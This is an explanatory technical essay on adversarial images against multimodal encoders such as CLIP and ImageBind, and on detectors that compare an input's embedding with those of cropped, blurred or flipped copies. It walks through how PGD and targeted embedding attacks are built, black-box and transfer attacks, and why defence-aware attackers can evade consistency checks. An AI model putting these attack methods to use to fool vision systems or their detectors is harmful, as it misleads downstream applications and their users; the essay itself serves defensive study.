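# Detecting adversarial inputs by comparing them with their augmentations, and why attacks built against the detector succeed

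## Adversarial inputs, embeddings and augmentations

An adversarial input is an image, sound or other input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misread it, though a person would not. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea back to 1988, followed by work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that an optimisation program can produce such inputs for neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many ways of detecting them. One of the simplest is to crop, blur, flip or recolour the input and check how much the model's internal representation of it changes. The representation usually changes little for an ordinary photograph and more for an adversarial one, at least when the attacker hasn't prepared for the check.

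### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding. When someone searches for "beach", a photo app can use encoders to find pictures of beaches that nobody has labelled. One encoder handles the photographs and another handles the typed word. Both produce lists of the same length, so a program can compare them directly. If the encoders are good, the word "beach" and a photograph of a beach get similar embeddings.

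The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when we treat them as arrows from a common origin:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same for shorter vectors such as u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For u and w = (−4, 3), the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0 and they are at right angles. The vector (6, 8) has similarity 1 with u because it points in the same direction, and length doesn't affect similarity.

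Contrastive training makes the directions meaningful. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* to train OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N real pairs score higher and the N² − N wrong pairings score lower. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included slightly more than a billion wrong pairings.

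For image i with embedding qᵢ, and texts with embeddings kⱼ (all scaled to length 1), the quantity that training pushes down is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(qᵢ · kᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the right text. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues learned it during training, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine similarity is only 0.2 higher than another's gets e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as much weight. So a matching pair only has to be closer than the wrong pairings, even if it isn't close in absolute terms.

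Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels in an encoder called ImageBind, compared with 0.09 between photographs and random labels. A similarity of 0.29 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, even though the photographs and labels match. This leaves a lot of empty space closer to any given text than genuine pictures of what it describes, and an attacker can use that space.

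*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extends the scheme from images and text to sound, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. It uses frozen image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and trains a new encoder for each added type of input on pairs that always include an image or video. This also aligned sound with text, although the training data contained no sound-text pairs. On ESC, a test set of sound recordings, ImageBind picked the right written label 66.9% of the time.

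### How an attacker builds an adversarial input

Digital images usually store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value, expressed as a fraction of 255. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by 1. Zhang and colleagues treat 16/255, about 6% of the full range, as the standard bound.

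*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how changing pixel values by one brightness step can affect a network's output. It starts with the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who changes each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one brightness step (1/255) shifts the sum by about 590·m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by about 1.5·m if the weights are of similar size. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

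An attack with a budget of only 1/255 can make CLIP misclassify nearly every image in a collection. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) compares CLIP's accuracy on nine image collections before and after such an attack. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on photographs of food.

To find the right nudges, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the mistake the attacker wants. Then the program repeats three operations:

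1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every colour value, this tells the attacker whether raising it or lowering it would help.
2. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the helpful direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, so all the values move by the same amount.
3. Clip back to the budget. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the "projection".

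Suppose a single value in the image starts at 120, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so clipping returns it to 128. The value may fall later if changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient's direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single full-size step, which is faster but makes a weaker attack.

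Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better adversarial inputs. They tested classifiers on small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the conjecture is a working assumption for large encoders.

The attacker's loss function depends on the aim. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong answer, from targeted ones, which seek a wrong answer chosen in advance. Against an encoder, an untargeted attack moves the input's embedding away from its correct position, while a targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of something else, such as a sentence. Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks, using 1 minus the cosine similarity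 to the target embedding as the loss. In one demonstration, they altered an image of a Magritte painting of an apple so that its embedding matched that of a remark by Magritte about how things hide other things, and the image still looked like the painting.

They also measured the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen label as its target. At a budget of 1/255, the average similarity to the target was 0.57, and ImageBind assigned the attacker's label to 93% of the images. At 16/255, the figures were 0.96 and 100%. Both similarities are far higher than the 0.29 between real photographs and their own labels.

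An attack of this kind can affect more than one application. In many systems, an encoder turns the input into an embedding, and a second program uses it for classification, search, captioning or image generation. If the second program receives only the embedding, it can't check the pixels, so it treats any image with the embedding of "a cat" as a cat. The attacker needn't know which programs use the embedding. Zhang and colleagues fed their attacked embeddings to an image generator, and a separate classifier recognised the attacker's target in 64% of the resulting pictures, whereas clean embeddings produced a recognisable picture of the right thing only 42% of the time. Every application on a shared encoder receives the wrong embedding, though how convincing the resulting error is depends on the application.

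The same images can also work on related encoders. Those that Zhang and colleagues built on an OpenCLIP model worked on ImageBind every time, which is unsurprising because ImageBind's image encoder comes from OpenCLIP. They worked 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which has a different architecture. Images optimised against two OpenCLIP models at once worked on AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

### Augmentations and rough invariance

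An augmentation changes an image without changing its meaning. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) gives standard definitions of three. A random flip mirrors the image left to right half the time. A random crop keeps a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image. Colour jitter shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Other common augmentations are blur, JPEG compression, small rotations and changes of perspective. For example, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a study of attacks built on CLIP, uses rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image's size.

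Some encoders are trained directly to be insensitive to these changes. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SimCLR, which uses no captions. It makes two random augmentations of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring, and treats them as the matching pair. All the other augmented pictures in the batch serve as wrong pairings. Training therefore rewards the encoder for giving altered copies of the same picture embeddings that point in the same direction.

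CLIP is a less clear case, because its only augmentation in training was a random square crop. The rest of its stability presumably comes from the captions. People write "a dog on a beach" whether the dog faces left or right and whether the photograph is sharp or slightly soft, so the loss does little to separate the embeddings of such pictures. ImageBind inherits whatever stability its frozen OpenCLIP image encoder has. Its training images were cropped and recoloured, but this could only affect the encoders for the other kinds of input.

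The invariance is only approximate. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's embeddings barely move under flips and changes of brightness or contrast, but move more under blur and colour jitter. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that details of image processing and camera settings can be recovered from the embeddings alone, including details too subtle for a person to see. These traces sometimes changed what the encoder identified in the picture.

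Mirroring a photograph changes many of its colour values by far more than 16/255 but barely moves its embedding. An adversarial perturbation changes no colour value by more than 16/255, yet it moves the embedding wherever the attacker chooses. The detector uses this difference by averaging the similarity between an input and its augmentations into a consistency score and treating inputs with low scores as suspect.

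### Detection and robustness

Detecting an adversarial input differs from classifying it correctly. A robust model classifies a doctored picture of a stop sign as a stop sign, while a detector may simply flag the picture or refuse to process it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) states the difference exactly for classifiers. A classifier is robust on an input at distance ε if it correctly labels the input and every altered version within ε. A classifier with a detector attached can also output "reject". It is robust on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would count as robust on every input.

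In theory, detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them correctly, because refusing a tampered input also counts as a success. Tramèr notes that most researchers have held this view. An encoder on its own doesn't predict labels, so a detector attached to one only decides whether to pass the embedding on. The burden on ordinary users is measured by the false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags.

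### What the attacker knows

A detector's measured success depends on how much the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and optimises only to fool the model. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool the model and evade the detector at the same time. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector, so has to train a substitute and develop the attack against that.

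The more common term "white-box" has more than one meaning. NIST uses it for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its defences. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the encoder's parameters and gradients, whether or not the attacker knows about a detector. A white-box attack in their sense can therefore be a zero-knowledge attack in Carlini and Wagner's. When a paper reports that a detector caught white-box attacks, it is worth checking whether the attacker knew about the detector.

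The attacker with the least access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a commercial service can. This attacker can't compute gradients, so they try changes roughly at random and keep those that help, which is slower. Zhang and colleagues fooled ImageBind this way with a 98% success rate, using about 19,000 queries per image. Against Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder with secret workings, they reached 42% by starting from images they had prepared on open encoders, at a cost of about $108 per hundred images.

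A detector based on augmentations can keep little secret from any of these people. Its only trained part is the encoder, which is often public, and its augmentations are standard in image-processing libraries. An attacker who suspects such a check can guess most of it and optimise against it from the start, which makes the attack "defence-aware", or adaptive. NIST advises testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

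## How the detector turns embeddings into an alarm

To run the check, a defender needs the encoder, a list of k augmentations and one number, the threshold τ. For each incoming input x, the program works through four steps:

1. Embed x with the encoder f, which gives f(x).
2. Make k altered copies T₁(x), …, Tₖ(x), for example a crop, a blurred copy and a mirror image, and embed those too.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between f(x) and the embedding of each copy, and average the k results. The average is the consistency score, s(x).
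4. Flag x if s(x) is below τ. Otherwise, pass f(x) on to the search engine, classifier or chatbot that needs it.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ cos( f(x), f(Tᵢ(x)) )

Suppose a defender uses four augmentations and sets τ at 0.77. A holiday photograph has similarities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.91 with its four copies, so its score is 0.89 and it passes. A doctored version has similarities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.43, so its score is 0.37 and the program flags it. The calculation doesn't require a label for the photograph or a guess about what the attacker wanted.

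The defender can set τ without seeing any attacks. They score a set of clean images and set τ so that only a chosen share of the scores fall below it. With 1,000 clean images and a false-alarm target of 5%, τ is roughly the 50th-lowest score. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this method with ten augmentations and a 5% target. A new kind of attack doesn't require a new threshold, but the method controls only the false-alarm rate. The detection rate depends on where adversarial inputs score relative to τ, which the defender can't learn from clean images.

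The collection also has to be large. If a defender sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among 100 clean images, the real false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, because the threshold depends on a few unusual images.

### Feature squeezing

The idea is older than CLIP. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) applied it to ordinary image classifiers, which output a probability for every class on a fixed list. They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. So they "squeezed" the image by removing some of that detail, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

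One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. Four bits per colour allow only 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Both 120 and 124 round to 119, so an attacker who raises a value from 120 to 124 has no effect. But rounding can also turn a change of 1 into a change of 17, because 127 rounds to 119 and 128 rounds to 136. The other squeezers blur the image. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area.

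Feature squeezing compares predictions, where the later detectors compare embeddings. If g(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities, the score for one squeezer is

‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

which means adding up the absolute differences, class by class. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the original and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 after squeezing. The score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.60. The possible range is 0 to 2, and here a high score is suspicious.

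Xu and colleagues used two or three squeezers at once and kept the largest score, because different squeezers expose different attacks. Rounding removes small changes spread over the whole image, while median smoothing is better at removing large changes to a few pixels. With the maximum, one squeezer is enough to expose an attack. An average can hide that squeezer's result. For example, with six augmentations, five similarities of 0.9 and one of 0.1 still average 0.77. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the maximum, which is that it also picks out whichever squeezer does the most damage to a clean image.

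They tested the detector on eleven attacks, nine of which they ran on ImageNet photographs. None of the attacks took the detector into account. The thresholds came from clean images only, with a target of 5% false alarms:

| Images | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour images) | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 85.94% | 8.33% |

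The overshoot on ImageNet is about what one would expect from a small calibration set. Xu and colleagues used about half of their 900 clean photographs to set the threshold.

The detection rates average results from very different attacks. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 91% of the images from each version of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for very small changes. It caught only 64% of those from the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD) and 43% of those from the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Xu and colleagues were surprised that two of the oldest attacks evaded detection most often. They suspected that squeezing works well on small perturbations and that these attacks make larger ones.

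The detector also caught a smaller share of successful attacks when its false-alarm rate was lowered for a comparison with a rival detector. It caught 62% on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 1.28%, and 79% on MNIST at a rate of 0.40%.

The ImageNet threshold, 1.21 out of a possible 2, shows a weakness of comparing predictions. A score of 1.21 means that squeezing has moved about 61% of the probability to other classes, and about one in twenty clean training photographs scored higher. A classifier that gives two dog breeds similar probabilities can switch from one to the other after a slight blur, even if its internal representation has barely changed. Comparing embeddings avoids this problem, works for encoders without a list of classes, and protects every application that uses the embedding.

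The simplest version uses a single augmentation. The detector in *TTP* (2025), short for test-time padding, adds a border to the image, embeds the image with CLIP before and after, and compares the cosine similarity of the two embeddings with one fixed threshold. The full method then adjusts the border on flagged images until CLIP's answers become more confident.

### Scores on ImageBind and AudioCLIP

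Zhang and colleagues tested the version with several augmentations on their own targeted attack, a standard one not designed to evade the detector. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and compared the clean and adversarial images with six kinds of altered copy: JPEG compression, blur, a small rotation or shift, colour jitter, a mirror image and a change of perspective.

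| Encoder | Average score, clean | Average score, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.8828 (± 0.07) | 0.3725 (± 0.14) | 0.51 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.8937 (± 0.06) | 0.3284 (± 0.15) | 0.57 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how much the scores vary. On ImageBind, the embeddings of a clean photograph and its altered copies are about 28 degrees apart on average, compared with about 68 degrees for an adversarial image and its copies. The adversarial angle is nearly as wide as the 73 degrees between an ordinary photograph and its correct label, even though the adversarial image and its copies look alike to a person.

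The two encoders have different architectures, so their similar gaps are some evidence that the effect isn't specific to one of them. But both descend from CLIP-style models, and 100 photographs is a small sample. The experiment is easy to repeat because Zhang and colleagues published the code and put the computing time for this part at about six minutes.

They reported the averages but did not set a threshold or measure a detection rate. We can roughly estimate the rate from their figures by assuming that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution.

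In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. For a 5% false-alarm rate on ImageBind, the threshold is therefore

τ = 0.8828 − 1.645 × 0.07 ≈ 0.768

That threshold is (0.768 − 0.3725) / 0.14 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations above the average adversarial score. About 99.8% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the detector would catch about that share of these attacks. The same calculation for AudioCLIP gives a threshold of 0.795 and a detection rate of about 99.9%.

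The usual summary of such results is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the same assumption, the ImageBind scores give an AUC of about 0.999.

### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, so a detector with an AUC of 0.999 can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial and a service receives a million inputs. The detector catches nearly all of the 100 adversarial inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, or about 50,000. The service therefore gets about 500 false alarms for each true one.

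The obvious response is to lower the threshold. The normal approximation suggests that this would cost very little:

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Standard attacks caught | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.768 | 99.8% | about 500 |
| 1% | 0.720 | 99.3% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.666 | 98.2% | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.622 | 96.3% | about 1 |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so clean scores can fall much further below their average than they can rise above it. Their distribution probably has a longer lower tail than a bell curve, and the false alarms come from that tail. A sample of 100 photographs is too small to measure a false alarm rate of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Defenders who want such low rates have to measure them on many more images.

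Kadvil and colleagues saw the same effect at much higher attack rates. When half of their test images were adversarial, about 96% of the alarms were correct. When 5% were adversarial, only about 57% of the alarms were correct, although the detector still caught nearly every attack. Even 5% is a high attack rate for an ordinary photo service.

### Clean inputs that fail the check

False alarms are more likely for some images than others, because the check relies on augmentations preserving an image's meaning, and they don't always do so. A mirrored photograph of a beach still shows a beach, but mirrored writing is hard to read, so an encoder that has learned to recognise words may embed a shop sign or a scanned page quite differently after a flip. Blur can remove the markings that distinguish two similar birds, and a crop can cut out a small object near the edge. Someone who mostly uploads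 scanned documents could see far more false alarms than the average user.

Xu and colleagues measured how much blurring clean images lowers a classifier's accuracy. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 69.7% of clean photographs without blurring, 65.4% after median smoothing with a 2 by 2 pixel window, and 62.1% with a 3 by 3 window. The larger window lowered accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, even though the blur is hard for a person to notice.

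A threshold can also work less well on a different kind of image. Kadvil and colleagues set theirs on MS-COCO, a captioning dataset of everyday scenes, and then applied it to photographs from Flickr8k, another captioning dataset. The detector still caught nearly every attack but flagged more clean images. The researchers conclude that defenders need to recalibrate the threshold for each kind of data.

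Thresholds for consistency checks may still carry over to new kinds of images better than those for some other detectors. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) set thresholds for several detectors on ImageNet photographs, with a target of 0.5% false alarms, and tested them on food, texture and satellite images. The padding check of *TTP* flagged between 0.05% and 0.15% of the clean images in each collection, and feature squeezing flagged between 0.15% and 0.65%. GeoLID, a detector based on the geometry of an input's internal features, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. A plausible reason is that a consistency check compares each input with an altered copy of itself, so it doesn't flag an image merely for being unusual. Each collection had only 2,000 clean test images, so a rate of 0.05% is a single false alarm.

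### Paying for the extra encoder passes

A check with k augmentations needs k + 1 passes through the encoder instead of one. With the six augmentations that Zhang and colleagues use, that is seven passes, so a company that only embeds photographs for a search index would do about seven times as much computing. The copies can go through the encoder together as one batch, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

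For a chatbot that describes images, the extra passes add little time, because writing the text takes much longer than embedding the picture. Kadvil and colleagues built VALD for such systems. On their hardware, LLaVA took 1.8 seconds to caption an image with no defence and 1.9 seconds with a consistency check on ten altered copies.

They also changed what happens after an alarm. VALD doesn't reject a flagged image. It starts a slower examination:

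1. The consistency check lets through about 95% of clean images, and the chatbot answers as usual.
2. For each remaining image, the chatbot captions the original and all ten altered copies, which takes about 18 seconds.
3. A small text encoder compares the eleven captions. If they agree closely enough, the original caption stands. This clears up to another 1% of clean images.
4. If the captions disagree, a larger language model combines them into one. It keeps the details that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice. This takes another 2.8 seconds.

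An image that goes through every stage of VALD takes 22.9 seconds, compared with 52.7 seconds for SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that applies its full procedure to every image. If attacks are very rare and 5% of clean images fail the first check, VALD's timings imply an average of roughly 3 seconds per image. Most of the increase over 1.8 seconds comes from false alarms.

A false alarm in VALD therefore delays the user's answer by about 20 seconds but doesn't block it. Captions of clean images were as close to human-written ones with the defence as without it. This makes a 5% false-alarm rate much easier to tolerate than in a system that blocks every flagged upload. The last stage can go wrong, though. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the chatbot described three in most of the altered copies, so the combined caption also had three.

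Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD with three attacks on three chatbots, mainly with a perturbation budget of 16/255. MF-ii and MixAttack use the parameters of the vision encoder. M-Attack is a black-box method that builds its images with random crops, which makes them harder to disrupt by cropping. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, the detection stages caught at least 99.1% of the images from every attack. On Qwen3-VL, they caught 98.7% for MF-ii, 91.2% for MixAttack and 95.5% for M-Attack. The caption comparison can only clear images that the consistency check has flagged, so the consistency check alone must have flagged at least as many of the attack images.

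Most of the attacked images that the detector missed seem to have been failed attacks. When Kadvil and colleagues sent every image through the full procedure, the captions of attacked images were almost exactly as good as with the detector switched on. If the detector had missed many successful attacks, the full procedure should have improved those captions noticeably. M-Attack's crops make it partly resistant to this kind of defence, but none of the three attacks was built to raise VALD's consistency score.

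### Reaching 27 false alarms in 100,000

Wan and Yang designed VoteAlign to make false alarms rare enough that a defender could act on every alarm. It takes internal features from three depths of CLIP during the single pass that CLIP runs anyway, without using augmentations. Three small networks, trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, each score the input, and VoteAlign averages the scores. It raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier, using the same features, also flags the input.

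The linear classifier removes false alarms that no threshold could remove without also missing attacks. Wan and Yang trained the whole system ten times. On average, the classifier cut false alarms by 62%, while missed attacks rose from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

Wan and Yang also set the threshold so that, if the clean images are a fair sample, the true false-alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target. This is more careful than using a percentile of the clean scores, because it allows for an unlucky choice of images. For a target of 0.1%, the rule needs at least 2,995 clean images, since with fewer, even the highest clean score might be too low a threshold. They used 50,000.

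Wan and Yang counted 27 false alarms on 100,000 other clean photographs. If 1 input in 10,000 were adversarial, that rate would give about three false alarms for each true one, compared with 500 in the example above. VoteAlign adds 2.62 milliseconds to CLIP's processing time per image.

Feature squeezing and the padding check were tested on the same images as the trained detector, with a target of 0.1% false alarms for every detector. This is the most direct comparison between consistency checks and a trained detector. The attacks were PGD with 40 and 100 steps, two versions of APGD (which adjusts its own step size) with different loss functions, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. All of them used a perturbation budget of 3/255 and were designed to make CLIP give any wrong label.

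| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 79 | 21.46% | 29.26% | 35.75% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 98.76% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

Feature squeezing does badly at this false-alarm rate, as its results at 1.28% suggested it might. The padding check does well with just one augmentation, except against APGD-DLR, where it detects only 59% of the successful attacks, compared with nearly 100% for APGD-CE. APGD-DLR has no information about the padding and differs from APGD-CE only in the loss function it uses to fool the classifier. The 99.8% rate estimated for Zhang and colleagues' images therefore can't be assumed for other standard attacks, particularly as their attack had a much larger budget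 and a chosen target.

VoteAlign's own results are similarly limited. Its networks were trained on PGD images and also detected the other four attacks, but all five are optimised only to fool the classifier. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to attacks of that kind.

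## Why adversarial inputs move when they are augmented

Attacks such as PGD use gradients to optimise a perturbation for one exact image, so the perturbation works well only if the pixels stay unchanged. When a defender crops, blurs or flips the image, the perturbation loses much of its effect. The embedding moves back towards that of the original photograph, which lowers the consistency score.

### Thousands of small pushes

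The weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues gives an idea of how much an augmentation can undo. The attacker only gets the full shift of about 590·m, where m is the average size of a weight, if all 150,528 one-step changes push the same way. Suppose an augmentation leaves a share p of them pushing the right way and reverses the rest. If the weights are of similar size, the shift becomes

(2p − 1) × 590·m

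With 75% of the changes still pushing the right way, the attacker loses half the effect. With 50%, almost nothing is left.

Suppose an attacker has changed the values in a row of pixels by +4, −4, +4, −4 and so on. A simple blur replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, so a change of +4 becomes (−4 + 4 − 4)/3, or about −1.3. Every change shrinks to a third of its size and reverses its sign. Moving the image by one pixel also reverses the signs, but without shrinking the changes. But if the photograph has an edge where the brightness jumps from 60 to 180, the blur turns it into 60, 100, 140, 180, which is still clearly an edge. The photograph also contains many clues to the same object, such as a dog's ears, fur, legs and outline, so an encoder can lose some detail and still recognise the dog.

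Real perturbations are less regular than this, but they do depend on fine detail. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after applying a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps only gradual changes in brightness. As the filter got stronger, the embeddings of clean photographs changed slowly, while those of adversarial images made with PGD and AutoAttack changed sharply, even at a budget of 1/255.

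Photographs with random noise of up to 4/255, similar in size to the attacker's changes, behaved almost exactly like clean ones when filtered. So the fragility comes from how the attacker arranges the changes.

Nie and colleagues then restricted attacks to particular levels of detail. CLIP's embeddings moved much further when the perturbation used medium and fine detail. An attack confined to gradual changes needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a fine-detail attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy marks. An attacker with a small budget therefore has good reason to use the detail that blurring removes. But Zhang and colleagues treat 16/255 as the standard budget, and an attacker with that budget isn't confined to fine detail.

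Loss of detail can't explain why flips disrupt attacks, because a mirror image has exactly as much fine detail as the original. Flips seem to disrupt them because CLIP's training made its embeddings of ordinary photographs stable under mirroring, but did nothing to make the effect of a meaningless pattern of tiny changes equally stable.

### Back towards the original meaning

An embedding could move far after an augmentation and still end up somewhere meaningless. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured where it goes. They attacked a large CLIP model on eight image collections with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, which reduced its average accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding strong random noise, up to 48/255, to every image raised accuracy on the adversarial images to 60.5% and lowered it on clean images to about 65%.

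The noise contains no information about the right answer, so the adversarial images must still have contained most of what CLIP needed to recognise the object. As the noise got stronger, the embeddings of adversarial images also moved steadily closer to those of clean images with the same noise, which supports this conclusion.

### Drifts that line up

The consistency score uses only the distance an embedding moves. If augmentations undo part of an attack, the embeddings of the altered copies should also move in roughly the same direction. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use this to repair an embedding as well as to detect an attack. For an image x with altered copies x₁, …, xₙ, they define the drift of each copy, the mean drift and a score for how well the drifts agree:

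dᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ)

d̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

τ = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

Here τ is an agreement score, not the detector's threshold, which is also written τ. Suppose an image has two copies whose drifts are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and each drift has a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the agreement score is 0.71. If the drifts are instead (3, 4) and (4, 3), their mean is (3.5, 3.5) and the score is 0.99. The drifts in the two examples have similar lengths, 4 and 5, so distance alone would barely distinguish them.

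Su and Balogh tested the score on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, using ten steps of PGD at 4/255 and five copies of each image made by flipping and rotating. The drifts pointed in similar directions for adversarial images but were scattered for clean ones, and the AUC was close to 1 on every dataset they checked.

"Scattered" is relative, though. A rough model makes this clearer. Suppose the n copies lie around a common centre, each at distance s from it and in unrelated directions, which in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the original lies at distance D from the same centre, the agreement score is

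τ = √[ (D² + s²/n) / (D² + s²) ]

With five copies, an original at the centre scores 0.45, one as far from the centre as its copies (D = s) scores 0.77, and one three times as far away scores 0.96. A clean image should resemble its own copies, so 0.77 is a reasonable guess for its score. Su and Balogh's results fit this guess. When they set the threshold at 0.7 or lower, ATAC "corrected" so many clean images that accuracy on them collapsed. They chose 0.85, which in this model flags originals more than about 1.4 times as far from the centre as their copies.

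*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with a much wider set of changes. The method makes 31 altered copies of each image and keeps the 16 versions on which CLIP's prediction is most confident. The agreement scores for clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs form two separate peaks.

### The sign of ATAC's correction

If the agreement score is above 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with

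f* = f(x) + α·d̄, with α = 7

and scales the result to length 1. As printed, this moves the embedding the wrong way. Each drift is f(x) − f(xᵢ), so it points from the copy to the original, and adding the mean drift takes the embedding further from the copies.

Suppose all the embeddings lie on a line, with the clean photograph at 0. An attacker moves the photograph to 10, and altered copies of the attacked photograph average 4. The mean drift is 10 − 4 = 6. Adding the drift to 10 gives 16, which is further from the clean photograph, while subtracting it gives 4, which is closer.

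Su and Balogh describe the correction as an estimate of the reverse of the attacker's shift, which requires subtracting the drift. Their pseudocode for attacking ATAC repeats the printed formulas. Liu and colleagues define the drift the other way round, as the copy's embedding minus the original's, so they are consistent in adding it. The simplest explanation is a sign error in ATAC's notation, since moving further in the attacker's direction could hardly produce the accuracies Su and Balogh report. The error doesn't affect detection, because reversing every drift also reverses the mean and leaves the cosines unchanged.

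A step size of α = 7, with the right sign, moves the embedding in the example from 10 to 10 − 42 = −32. This is far beyond the clean photograph, on the side opposite the attack.

### What the attacker gives away

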